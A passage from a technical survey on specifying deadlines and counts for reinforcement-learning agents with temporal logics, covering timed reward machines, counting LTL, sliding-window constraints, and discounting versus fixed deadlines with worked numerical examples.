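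Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, add clocks to a reward machine, an automaton that also gives out the reward. Their machine keeps a list of running timers and adds a new one whenever a timed condition begins, so it also works when steps take varying amounts of real time. The network that chooses the actions receives the list as part of its input. In a related design, timed reward machines, the reward itself depends on a clock.

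The machine treats the agent's position as slightly uncertain and divides a total weight of 1 between its memory values. In the worked example, the agent must be within 1 unit of position 4 and, whenever it leaves this region, return within one time unit. At position 3.1, close to the edge, the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to being inside. It leaves half of the remaining 0.4 with the general rule and moves the other half to a new timer. At each step, the agent earns 0.1 times the weight on accepting values, which is 0.08 here because the 0.2 on the running timer earns nothing. If a timer runs out, its weight moves to a failure value and produces no further reward. The agent therefore permanently loses part of its reward with each near miss, and it also has a mild incentive to return early.

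Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with a return of 1, the upper limit, satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the proof requires the full reward at every step, so in the worked example it does not cover any policy that ever starts a timer.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their machine on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each, one coordinate had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder version also required the agent to return to the central region within 30 steps after each visit to either target. They compared their machine with agents that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the coordinate and with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

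Without the response obligation, the reward machine reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the other methods in four of the five tasks. Adding the obligation made the other methods substantially worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. The agents that had to work out the timing from raw history had all the information they needed, at least when they saw 500 values, since no run was longer. The comparison doesn't show how much the clock alone contributed, because the other agents also received a different reward, based on the margin by which the run so far met or missed the formula.

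The list has room for 50 timers, and the machine treats the weight of any further timer as a failure. The general construction starts a new timer for each visit, although one would be enough in this task because a single return to the centre satisfies the requirement from all earlier visits.

### Fixing the times in advance

Another approach replaces each deadline with an exact time. For a task such as "reach A by step 160 and reach B by step 160", *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) picks concrete times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, and trains one policy that takes the chosen times as input. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the current target, plus a bonus of 20 for each target reached and another 20 for finishing the whole task. To choose the times, the method uses the critic, a network trained to predict the total reward, and searches for the times with the highest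 prediction. For a simulated four-legged robot, the critic learned to give low scores to any plan that put the first target before step 40, because the robot could not get there that fast.

Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas in each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs per formula. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met the formula.

| System | TGPO with search | Other methods |
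|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | 87.5 | 84.1 (best) |
| Quadrotor drone | 86.5 | mostly below 10 |
| Four-legged robot | 61.6 | mostly below 10 |

The best alternative on the plane was the 2016 stored-history method, which did far worse on the other systems. Each alternative had ten attempts per starting position and only the best counted, while TGPO had one attempt, so the comparison if anything favours the alternatives.

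In a further test on the plane, agents that saw neither the time nor any record of their progress succeeded 11.4% of the time. With the same rewards, adding the current step raised this to 47.5%, and adding flags for progress as well raised it to 84.6%. Even with the time and the flags, agents that received only a final score for the formula succeeded 11.7% of the time. An agent with a countdown can detect that it has failed, but if the deadline is long and the reward comes only at the end, it may never succeed often enough to learn what it should have done instead.

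Exact times suit these systems because they move predictably. In the slippery corridor, a robot required to arrive at exactly step 4 would sometimes arrive at step 5, which misses the exact time but meets the deadline. Meng and colleagues also exclude formulas of the form G(F …), and therefore response obligations, because each step covered by the "always" would need its own exact time. They tested at most five exact times.

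Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define a region for every moment of the run. They construct this moving region, which they call a spatiotemporal tube, so that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The agent observes its state and the time. Its reward is positive inside the tube, highest at the centre, and negative outside, so it gets feedback throughout the run instead of only at the end.

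In one test, a wheeled robot had to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35. Computing the tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. In another, a cart had to swing a pole upright within 5 seconds and then be at one place and later another at set times. Computing the tube took 25 seconds, and training took 15 minutes. A simulated spacecraft also needed about 15 minutes of training. An existing formula-based controller for the spacecraft needs no training and computes each action in a microsecond, but it exceeded the limits of the spacecraft's actuators, while the trained agent stayed within them.

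Jagabathula and colleagues report no success rates and say their method offers no hard safety guarantee. The cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it had to be in its first target region. A tube fixed before the run also cannot change in response to events. To meet a six-step deadline for rings at unknown times, the robot would have to deliver often enough to be ready for a ring at any moment, even if nobody rang.

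### A deadline as a training aid

A deadline can help even when the task doesn't have one. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained a pole-balancing cart to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. The reward per step was 1 at first, 2 once the cart had reached A, and 10 in B. Some agents reached A and stayed near it, much like the robot at the depot, although here going on to B would have earned far more reward.

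Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a rule that ends the run if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. The rule cannot end a 500-step run before step 400, so an agent that lingers near A loses at most about 200 in reward. All ten agents trained with the rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, the level of an agent that completes the task, while some of the ten trained without it stayed at around 800.

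## How does "at least n" work, and why does it also need a deadline?

To require three deliveries instead of one, a designer has to add a way to count them. The count is easy to write and track, but it sets no deadline, and it works only if the formula defines exactly what counts as one delivery.

### Writing the count

In plain LTL, the formula for two deliveries extends to three with one more layer:

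F(delivered ∧ X F(delivered ∧ X F delivered))

Without the next-step operators X, a single delivery would make all three layers true at once, because "eventually" includes the present step.

A nested formula for n deliveries has n layers. *Counting CTL* (Meyer, 2010) gives the example of a cash machine that must not pay out after three mistakes. The nested formula needs one layer per mistake, while a counting formula attaches the single condition "error ≥ 3" to one operator.

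*Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) adds counting conditions to LTL. In its notation, ♯p is the number of steps so far at which p was true, and ⊤ is a formula that is always true. "At least three deliveries" becomes F[♯delivered ≥ 3]⊤. ♯⊤ counts every step, so the condition can also include a deadline. For example, F[♯delivered ≥ 3 ∧ ♯⊤ ≤ 13]⊤ requires at least three deliveries within the 13 steps from 0 to 12.

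Every formula of this kind has an equivalent in plain LTL, so the counters make formulas shorter but don't express any new requirements. Suppose that somewhere in the run the robot must make 1,000 deliveries with no breakage in between. Plain LTL needs at least 999 nested "until" operators for this, while the counting formula only has to contain the number 1,000. Counting formulas are harder to check, however, and in the worst case checking a system against one takes memory exponential in the formula's length. If formulas may also subtract one count from another, as in "deliveries minus rings", no algorithm can do the check for every formula.

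For continuous time, logicians added a separate counting operator for every n, and a few simple operators would not have been enough. *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* shows that no set of operators can state "n times within the next time unit" for every n if there is a limit on how deeply their definitions nest "for every" and "there is". *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015), by Krishna, Madnani and Pandya, adds counting to metric temporal logic.

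For learning, the designer turns the formula into an automaton, as with the countdown. The automaton starts at 0, adds 1 at every step where "delivered" is true, and moves to "done" at the third delivery. A count of n needs n + 1 memory values, so the robot needs four. The product MDP therefore has at most 5 × 4 = 20 states.

### Two deliveries and then none

Like the automaton for a single eventual delivery, this one has no "failed" value. If the robot delivers two parcels and then waits at the desk forever, the counter stays at 2, and moving and waiting both still have a value of 1.

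Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, describe the same problem in software. A behavioural program consists of separate modules, ideally one for each requirement. Each module can request events, wait for them or block them, and the program may pick any event that some module requests and no module blocks. In their example, freight trains and maintenance trains must each approach a railway crossing at least three times, and passenger trains may approach at any time. The freight module requests three approaches, but nothing makes the program pick them. A checking tool found a run in which one freight train approaches, followed by an endless series of passenger trains.

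Another rule requires a maintenance train between any two freight trains. The program can let one freight train approach, then all three maintenance trains, then a second freight train. No maintenance train is left to come before the third freight train, so the rules prevent it from approaching.

One repair Yaacov and colleagues tried was a fixed schedule, in which each type of train approaches exactly once in each of the first three rounds. The program then meets every requirement, and the third freight train comes by the ninth approach, so the schedule is in effect a deadline. They object that it also forbids many runs that break no requirement, which can cause trouble when somebody later adds a requirement.

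Yaacov and colleagues propose "must-finish" tags instead. The freight module carries a tag until three freight trains have approached. A run is acceptable if no module keeps its tag forever. To enforce this, the program gets a reward of −1 for entering a tagged state and +1 for leaving one. It uses these rewards to calculate which events still leave a way to clear the tag, then picks among them at random. They prove that this rule keeps every acceptable run possible and produces an acceptable run with probability 1.

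The tags therefore rule out runs in which the third freight train never comes, but they do not limit how late it can come. A run with a million passenger trains before the third freight train is still acceptable. The designer must either allow such runs or set a deadline, which will also rule out some harmless runs.

### The latest possible start

If the agent can make at most one delivery per step, n deliveries take n different steps. With a deadline at step k, the latest they can happen is on steps k − n + 1 through k, so the first delivery must come by step k − n + 1. For three parcels due by step 12, the first must be delivered by step 10, and the idle run failed at that step.

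In the corridor, deliveries are at least four steps apart, so the latest possible delivery times are steps 4, 8 and 12. The robot has to leave the mail room by step 2, and if it leaves that late, it succeeds only if its wheels never slip. The table shows the probability of success for a robot that waits for some steps and then always moves.

| Steps waited at the start | One parcel by step 6 | Three parcels by step 12 |
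|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0 |

The second deadline is twice as long as the first, but the work takes ten successful moves instead of two. Each early wait therefore reduces the robot's chance of finishing in time by much more, which gives an agent that learns from this specification a clear signal to start at once.

The automaton now has to track both the deliveries made and the steps left. Many combinations cannot occur or have already failed, such as two deliveries missing with one step left. Excluding these leaves k − n + 1 clock values for each number of deliveries from 0 to n − 1. Adding "done" and "failed" gives n(k − n + 1) + 2 memory values, or 32 for three parcels by step 12. The formula is finitary, so the learning guarantee of Yang and colleagues applies to it, but not to the count without a deadline.

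### What counts as one delivery?

Suppose the designer had used the label "at the desk" instead of "delivered". In the one-parcel run, the robot reaches the desk at step 2 and stays there, so the label is true at steps 2, 3 and 4. The nested formula for three deliveries would be satisfied at step 4, after one parcel.

The formula therefore has to count arrivals. An arrival is a step at which the robot is not at the desk but will be at the next step, written ¬desk ∧ X desk. Replacing "delivered" with this in the nested formula stops the robot from getting credit for standing still. However, a robot that could turn round in the corridor might leave the desk and return without a parcel, so the formula must also require it to arrive with one.

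The same slip is easy to make with counting logics. In an example from Laroussinie and colleagues, two processes share a resource. Whenever the first process requests the resource, it must eventually get it, and until then the second may get access at most five times. Their formula counts the steps the second process spends using the resource, so it matches this description only if each use lasts one step.

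Sometimes the designer does want to count steps. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator to STL that requires a condition to hold for at least τ steps of an interval, in a row or not. In one example, a battery must charge at more than 100 kilowatts until the grid voltage settles, which must begin within two hours. Settling means that the voltage is below 1.1 times its normal level for at least 50 minutes of the following hour.

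Chen and colleagues also define how far the measured values could shift before the verdict changes, which is called spatial robustness. For "at least τ steps", it is the τ-th largest margin in the interval. In their worked example, a signal has to exceed 1 at four or more of seven steps, and the margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth-largest margin is 3, so any shift smaller than 3 leaves at least four steps above the limit. (The paper gives 4, which is a mistake.)

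They describe their logic as strictly more expressive than STL. But because it works in discrete steps, a designer could write "at least four of these seven steps" in plain STL by listing all 35 ways to choose four steps and joining them with "or". The operator is useful because such a list soon becomes too long to write, as it would for 3,000 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour.

A count of deliveries can also be too low. If the robot hands over three parcels at once, "delivered" is true at only one step, so the robot gets credit for one parcel. Counting LTL allows weights, so a designer can label each handover by its number of parcels and require 3·♯triple + 2·♯pair + ♯single ≥ 3.

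Counting arrivals with a parcel still doesn't ensure that the parcels are different. If the desk is an open tray, the robot could deliver a parcel, pick it up again and deliver it twice more. To rule this out, the designer can give each parcel its own label, as in F delivered_A ∧ F delivered_B ∧ F delivered_C. The automaton then needs more memory to track which parcels have arrived. If any three of ten parcels will do, it needs one value for no parcels, 10 for one parcel, 45 for two and one for "done", which makes 57 values instead of the four in a plain counter. Changing the environment can avoid this extra memory. If delivered parcels drop into a locked box, no parcel can arrive twice and a plain counter is enough.

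Yaacov and colleagues track each box separately in Sokoban, a puzzle game where a worker pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can trap a box for good. They gave each box its own must-finish tag, which is on whenever the box is off its target. Each box then has to keep returning to a target, so the worker cannot make up for a trapped box by pushing another one back and forth. On 20 random boards with one to three boxes, they compared these separate tags with a single tag for having all the boxes in place at once. The reward-based method took about as long with separate tags as with one, but its way of adding up rewards for several tags has not been proven correct. An automata-based method was slower with separate tags.

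### Fixed and sliding windows

Many tasks never end, so the designer wants a minimum count in each stretch of time. The weakest version is a minimum average. Gujarati (2019) gives the example of software that keeps a pendulum upright by recalculating the motor command every 10 milliseconds. The pendulum is stable in the long run if at least 76.51% of these calculations finish on time. But this average doesn't rule out missing the first 50 deadlines, which would leave the pendulum without feedback for half a second.

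A window limits such bursts. Suppose the robot must visit a charging station at least once every ten steps. With fixed windows, it must visit at least once in steps 0 to 9, at least once in steps 10 to 19, and so on. Visits at steps 0 and 19 comply but leave a gap of 19 steps. The robot can then visit at step 20, which counts for the third window, and stay away until step 39. With sliding windows, every ten consecutive steps must contain a visit, written G F≤9 visit, so the gap never exceeds ten steps.

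Both versions can be met with an average of one visit every ten steps. Fixed windows of five steps would also keep the gap below ten, but they require twice as many visits.

The two kinds of window need different amounts of memory. For a fixed window of w steps, the automaton tracks the steps left and the visits still missing, and restarts when the window ends. This takes (n + 1)(w − n + 1) values, including "failed". For a sliding window, the automaton must store the times of the last n visits, because the robot must make a new visit before the oldest one leaves the window. This takes one value for each way to choose n steps out of w, plus one for "failed".

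| Requirement | Fixed windows | Sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 steps | 20 | 11 |
| At least 3 in 12 steps | 40 | 221 |
| At least 3 in 30 steps | 112 | 4,061 |
| At least 15 in 30 steps | 256 | about 155 million |
| At least 298 in 300 steps | 897 | 44,851 |

For a single visit, the sliding window needs less memory than the fixed window, because a countdown like the drone's flag is enough. For larger counts, the fixed window needs much less. As with overlapping rings, a neural network can instead take a short list as input, in this case the times of the last n visits.

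Engineers of real-time systems have long studied sliding windows, because control software often still works after an occasional late calculation. An (m,k)-firm requirement states that at least m of any k consecutive jobs must meet their deadlines. The scheduler described in *(m,k)-firm constraints and DBP scheduling* (2008) stores the last k results of each task as a string of ones and zeros. It sets a task's priority by how many more deadlines the task can miss before it breaks its requirement. The choice of initial string matters. In one example, every task starts with a perfect record, and at time 16 one task breaks its requirement of meeting two deadlines in any four.

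Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, distinguish four requirements of this type. Each sets either a maximum number of missed deadlines or a minimum number of met deadlines in a window, counted either in total or consecutively. The paper also covers late jobs, which never count if the system stops them at their deadline, but count for the period in which they finish if the system lets them continue. The same question applies to the delivery robot, since a parcel that arrives too late for one window could count towards the next.

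Vreman, Pates and Maggio (2022), in *WeaklyHard.jl*, present a tool for analysing such requirements. One of the paper's examples builds the automaton for "at least one in any three", which has three states, one for each possible position of the last success. For "at most 2 misses in any 300 jobs", the last row of the table, the automaton has about 45,000 states. De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026), in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, call this size a notorious obstacle and replace the automaton with a compressed one that accepts every permitted sequence and possibly some others. A control system that is safe for all the accepted sequences is therefore safe for the permitted ones. The compressed automaton would not work as a source of reward, because an agent could earn credit for a sequence that breaks the requirement.

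Sliding windows can also limit how often something happens, since "at most m of w steps" means the same as "at least w − m steps without it". Chen and colleagues use this for an electricity standard that lets the voltage exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that is 16 steps out of 600,000. An automaton with a separate value for each possible placement of those 16 steps would need more than 10⁷⁹ values.

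### Learning with counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a reward machine with one or more counters. At each step, the machine can add to or subtract from a counter, and its rules can check whether a counter is at zero. For "at least three deliveries", the designer can load 3 into a counter, subtract 1 for each delivery and give the reward when the counter reaches zero. The machine needs the same small number of states however many deliveries the task requires.

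Counters also let a task require a number that nobody knows in advance. In one task, the agent sees the letter A a random number of times and must then find B, C and finally D as often as it saw A. A robot that must deliver one parcel for each order it receives would face the same problem. An ordinary reward machine can count to a fixed number if it has a state for each value of the count. Bester and colleagues write that ordinary reward machines cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state, but this is true only if the count has no upper limit.

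The learning algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning, uses the machine's rules, which the designer knows. After every real step, it also works out what would have happened at every other counter value and updates the estimates for all of them. When the robot makes its first delivery, the algorithm can calculate that the same delivery would have earned the reward if two parcels had already arrived, so the agent learns the value of the third delivery before it has made a second.

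Bester and colleagues compared their method with reward machines in three tests:

- In the letter task, the counting agent needed far fewer steps of experience over 40 trials. Part of the advantage comes from the design of the test, because the reward machines needed a separate machine and a separate policy for each possible number of letters.
- In an office, the agent had to collect a random number of letters, make exactly one coffee for each and deliver everything. The counting machine needed three states besides its final ones, while the reward machine grew with the maximum number of letters. The counting agent also learned faster in all the cases tested, with five trials each.
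- When the agent had to deliver exactly one letter, so that there was nothing to count, the two methods did about equally well.

The counters shorten the task description, but they do not shrink the product MDP, which still has a separate state for every value of every counter. Bester and colleagues keep the MDP finite by limiting the length of each run, which limits how high a counter can go.

Yaacov and colleagues tested whether a neural network can handle large counts. They used the railway crossing with n trains of each type (n from 50 to 300), up to four maintenance lines, and up to four freight trains allowed between maintenance trains. The number of states grew from about 3,000 to an estimated 11.6 billion. The network's median time to find a valid schedule stayed between 0.4 and 35 seconds and showed no clear link to n. The network receives each count as a number, so a higher count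 does not add any inputs.

However, the test left out the passenger trains, so every run ended after a limited number of trains, and the only way to fail was to use up the maintenance trains too early. The network had to learn a workable order, but it had no way to put off the last freight train forever.

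## Can discounting do the work of a deadline?

Under a six-step deadline, deliveries at steps 1 and 6 are equally good and a delivery at step 7 is worthless. With discounting, each step of delay lowers the reward. The designer picks a factor γ below 1, and a delivery at step t earns γᵗ instead of 1. For γ = 0.9, that is 0.81 at step 2, 0.53 at step 6 and 0.28 at step 12.

With discounting, waiting no longer ties with moving. A robot in the mail room that always moves has an expected value of 0.77, and one that waits a step first has 0.69. Q-learning also now has evidence against waiting under F delivered, which it lacked before. A single wait lowers its estimate for waiting from 1 to 0.9, so the robot tries moving next. Discounting does this without a countdown in the agent's state.

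Discounting doesn't help if the robot gets more reward by staying idle. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step at the depot, and each trip takes two steps with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the robot never leaves if the reward for a delivery is less than about 2, and it leaves at once if the reward is higher.

### A deadline drawn by chance

Suppose the robot's deadline is random and expires with probability 1 − γ at every step. The probability that it has not expired by step t is γᵗ, which is also the discounted reward for a delivery at step t. So a policy that maximises the discounted reward for one delivery also maximises the probability of beating the random deadline.

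Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, built a logic on this idea. In geometric LTL, each "eventually", "always" and "until" applies only for a random number of steps. With γ = 6/7, the deadline is six steps away on average:

| Delivery at step | Fixed deadline, step 6 | Random deadline, average 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.40 |
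| 7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.16 |

A random deadline is no closer to expiring after ten steps than when it started. The automaton therefore needs only three states, "waiting", "done" and "failed", whereas the fixed deadline needed eight values. Littman and colleagues tested a task on a 25-cell grid where the agent had to reach red without touching blue and then go on to green. The product MDP had 98 states.

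But under discounting, the robot also cannot change its plan as time runs out. With a fixed deadline at step 2, the best policy used the mail room's risky chute only when one step was left. With discounting, the robot in the mail room always uses the chute if γ is below about 0.60 and never uses it if γ is higher.

Geometric LTL can express tasks that a plain reward cannot. In one example, one action passes through a bad state and then surely reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal cleanly but gets stuck in a bad state for ever with probability p. The task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is right for every p below 1. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state produces the right choice when p = 0.1. When p = 0.3, no penalty does, because a stuck agent pays it again at every step. The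 geometric "until" fails at the first bad state, so only the second action can succeed. (The paper names the first action at this point, which contradicts its own calculation.)

Random expiry also makes a specification less sensitive to rare events. If an agent must stay in a good state forever but has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving it at each step, it satisfies the LTL formula with probability 0. If the "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99999. For a version of this example, Littman and colleagues bound the effect of an error in the estimated probabilities. With an expiry rate of 0.1, the computed satisfaction probability is off by at most 100 times the error.

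### Scoring how soon

Other logics score each run between 0 and 1 instead of using a random deadline. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (*Discounting in LTL*, 2014) argue that a time bound divides the future into a finite number of zones, while the difference between near and far is gradual. In their logic, the designer can pick any function η that falls steadily towards 0, such as 0.99ᵗ or 1/(t + 1). A run scores η(t) on the formula F_η delivered if the first delivery comes at step t.

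The ordinary operators can still be combined with F_η, so G F_η delivered scores a run by its longest wait for a delivery. With η(t) = 0.99ᵗ, a depot robot that delivers every 10 steps scores 0.91, and one that delivers every 100 steps scores 0.37. The robot that stays one step longer at the depot after each trip scores 0 because its waits keep growing, although it delivers infinitely often. A run scores above 0 exactly when its waits have some upper limit, however large, and no plain LTL formula can express that condition.

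The main result is an algorithm that takes a finite model of a system, a formula and a threshold, and decides whether every run of the system scores at least the threshold. It has to check only a limited number of steps ahead, because the discount factor eventually falls below any threshold above 0. For example, with η(t) = 0.99ᵗ, F_η delivered scores at least 0.5 only if a delivery comes by step 68, so setting a threshold turns the discount into a deadline. With exponential discounting, this problem is in the same complexity class as it is for plain LTL. If formulas may also average two scores, no algorithm can decide whether a formula stays above a threshold on every possible run.

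Scoring by the longest wait doesn't suit the slippery corridor, because the waits have no upper limit over an infinite run on slipping wheels, so every robot scores 0. Alur, Bastani and colleagues avoid this in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) by discounting every operator, including "always", and maximising the expected score. If a condition first fails at step n, the discounted "always", G_λ, scores it 1 − λⁿ. With λ = 0.99, a condition that first fails at step 500 still scores 0.993.

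Alur and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn near-optimal policies for every formula of this kind, which Yang and colleagues had shown to be impossible for F delivered. Two runs that agree for long enough have scores that differ by at most ε, and with λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, 459 steps are enough. The algorithm can ignore everything after that, so the proof in effect gives the task a deadline. However, the algorithm also stores the full history of labels, and even a single label has about 10¹³⁸ possible histories over 459 steps, so it is only of theoretical interest.

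A discounted formula can also create a delay that the specification doesn't state. Alur and colleagues give the example of an agent that may leave a room once and must satisfy G_λ inside ∧ F_λ outside. The score of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts' scores, so the agent does best when they are equal. With λ = 0.99 it stays in the room for 69 steps, and with λ = 0.999 for about 693.

If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In the example that proves this, the agent stays at the start for a random number of steps, then must spend time in a second place before moving to a third. The formula discounts the beginning of the stay in the second place more heavily than the arrival in the third. With factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the best stay in the second place is 7 steps after one step at the start, 13 after ten and 55 after fifty, so the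 agent has to remember an arbitrarily large number.

When all the operators in a formula share one discount factor, some policy with finite memory is always optimal, and Alur and colleagues show how to turn the formula into a reward machine. For F_λ delivered, the machine can give a reward of 0 at each step before the delivery and 1 − λ at every step from then on, so a delivery at step n gives a discounted total of λⁿ. Alur and colleagues also say that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear.

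### Speed at the expense of certainty

For a task that never ends, discounting can make an agent accept a risk of permanent failure. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) give an example in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, and Jackermeier and Abate (2024) work through it with numbers in *DeepLTL*. An agent must visit a good state infinitely often and chooses once between two loops. If it chooses the steady loop, it is certain to visit a good state every second step. In the fast loop it would visit one every step, but it gets into that loop only with probability 0.99, and otherwise ends up in a trap where it never sees a good state.

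Suppose each visit earns 1, discounted from the first visit onwards. The expected returns are:

- Steady loop: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- Fast loop: 0.99 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.99/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, the steady loop has a return of 5.3 and the fast loop 9.9. Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the fast loop has the higher return whenever 0.99 × (1 + γ) is more than 1, which is true for every γ above about 0.0101. An agent that maximises this return therefore chooses the fast loop at any discount factor a designer is likely to use, although the steady loop has the higher satisfaction probability.

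A γ closer to 1 does not help, because the comparison then approaches one between visits per step, 0.5 against 0.99. If the agent gets into the fast loop only with probability 0.6, it still prefers that loop for every γ above 0.67. (Voloshin and colleagues write that it does so for any γ, but at γ = 0.5 their own formula gives 1.33 for the steady loop and 1.2 for the fast one.)

For a single delivery, a higher γ does restore caution, as with the chute. The loops are a different case because the reward counts every visit, while the frequency of visits doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. Alur and colleagues' score depends on the worst wait instead of the number of visits. Under G_λ F_λ good, both loops score λ if they succeed, since the first good state comes one step after the start. The steady loop is worth λ and the fast one 0.99λ, so the agent chooses the steady loop whatever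 λ is.

### Ignoring the time between visits

Voloshin and colleagues solve the problem with eventual discounting, which shrinks the reward by a factor γ per visit instead of per step. Shah and colleagues used the same method in training. Any run with infinitely many visits then earns 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. With γ = 0.99, the steady loop earns 100 and the fast loop 99.

The return multiplied by 1 − γ would equal the satisfaction probability if failed runs earned nothing, but a run that visits a good state many times and then fails keeps the reward it earned. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the highest-return policy's satisfaction probability is at most 2 × log(1/γ) × O below the best possible, where O is the largest average number of visits to good states that any policy makes on its failed runs. For O = 5, the bound is about 0.10 with γ = 0.99 and 0.01 with γ = 0.999.

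A designer usually doesn't know O, which can be infinite if there are infinitely many policies. Even with γ = 0.999, a robot that makes 2,000 deliveries and then stops forever earns 86% of the full return. Voloshin and colleagues accept that some failing policies can't be told from good ones in practice.

Eventual discounting also makes the agent indifferent to delay again, so Jackermeier and Abate choose ordinary discounting, though they know it may lower the satisfaction probability. They argue that designers often prefer a faster policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed.

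How much less often depends on γ. For a single delivery, saving d steps justifies an extra failure probability of up to 1 − γᵈ. Jackermeier and Abate used γ = 0.998 for a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones, so saving 100 steps would justify an extra risk of up to 18%. On their 7 × 7 grid, γ was 0.94, so saving one step would justify up to 6%. Their agents also received a reward of −1 for breaking a constraint, which makes such risks less attractive.

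The trained agents succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on 16 tasks that can be finished in limited time. On the first grid task they needed 9.7 steps on average, while two earlier methods needed 15.3 and 29.5. All three methods used the same discount factors, so the difference doesn't come from discounting. Jackermeier and Abate describe a version with eventual discounting but don't test it, so their results don't show how much certainty of success the agents gave up for speed.

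### Which to use

A deadline can make time matter up to a set limit but not beyond it. G F≤2 good requires that from every step, a good state is at most two steps away. Both loops meet this requirement, so the agent compares only their probabilities and chooses the steady one. The table adds a slow loop that is certain to reach a good state at step 1 and then once every 1,000 steps. All discount factors are 0.99.

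| Measure | Fast loop | Steady loop | Slow loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 99 | 50.3 | 1.0 |
| Eventual discounting | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Discounted LTL, G_λ F_λ good | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Deadline, G F≤2 good | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary discounting suits a single task that should be done soon but has no due date, such as tidying a room. It needs no clock, and with a γ close to 1 the agent takes only small risks to save time. Eventual discounting is better if failure is permanent and delay doesn't matter. Where something happens at a known time, such as a battery running out, the designer needs a deadline, but a deadline too tight for the steady loop would force the agent to gamble. A deadline also gives a result that people can check. By contrast, an average discounted reward of 0.74 with γ = 0.99 could come from a robot that always delivers at step 30, or from one that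 delivers at step 2 three times out of four and never delivers otherwise.

A designer can also combine the two by putting the deadline in the formula and discounting the reward. For G F≤2 good, the agent can earn 1 at each step until it misses a deadline, with γ = 0.99. The steady loop then earns 100, the fast loop 99, and the slow loop, which misses its deadline at step 4, about 4. If people ring for ever, a careful robot goes longer than an idle one before its first late delivery, so this reward ranks it higher. Satisfaction probability could not rank it higher.

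## How are the deadline and the count chosen?

The robot's six-step deadline and count of three parcels were invented, but a designer with a real task needs a way to choose such numbers. The designer can leave the deadline open and let an algorithm search for the best one. Otherwise, the number can come from the environment's probabilities, recordings of past behaviour, or an outside need, such as a battery's capacity or a promise to customers.

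### Leaving the deadline open

The right deadline is hard to know in advance because it depends on how finely the model divides up time. If the designer describes the corridor as four short moves instead of two long ones, a reasonable deadline in steps roughly doubles. Prompt-LTL, a logic by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, adds an operator F_P ("promptly") to LTL so that the designer doesn't have to choose a number. For a given k, F_P p means the same as F≤k p, but k does not appear in the formula. A system satisfies the formula if a single k works for all its runs (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*, 2019).

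The depot robot that stays one step longer after each trip satisfies G F delivered but not G F_P delivered, because the gaps between its deliveries eventually exceed any fixed k. A robot that delivers once every million steps satisfies both. In the slippery corridor, even a robot that always moves does not satisfy G F_P delivered, because its waits have no upper limit.

Parametric LTL, by Alur, Etessami and colleagues, gives each time-bounded operator its own variable, as in G(ring → F≤x delivered), so a designer can look for the smallest x that the system can guarantee. If some x works, every larger one does too. For G≤y ("throughout the next y steps"), if some y works, every smaller one does too, so the designer looks for the largest y.

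In *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games*, Zimmermann (2011) treats the search as a game between the system and an opponent who controls the environment. In each round of his example, the opponent can request one or both of two resources, and the system can grant only one. The system answers every request within nine steps by alternating between the resources.

To find out whether any bound exists, algorithms use a technique by Kupferman and colleagues that removes the number altogether:

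1. The system gets an extra label, a colour, which it can switch between red and green at any step.
2. "p within k steps" becomes "p before the colour changes a second time", which plain LTL can express.
3. The colour must change infinitely often.
4. An ordinary LTL algorithm looks for a winning strategy with finite memory.

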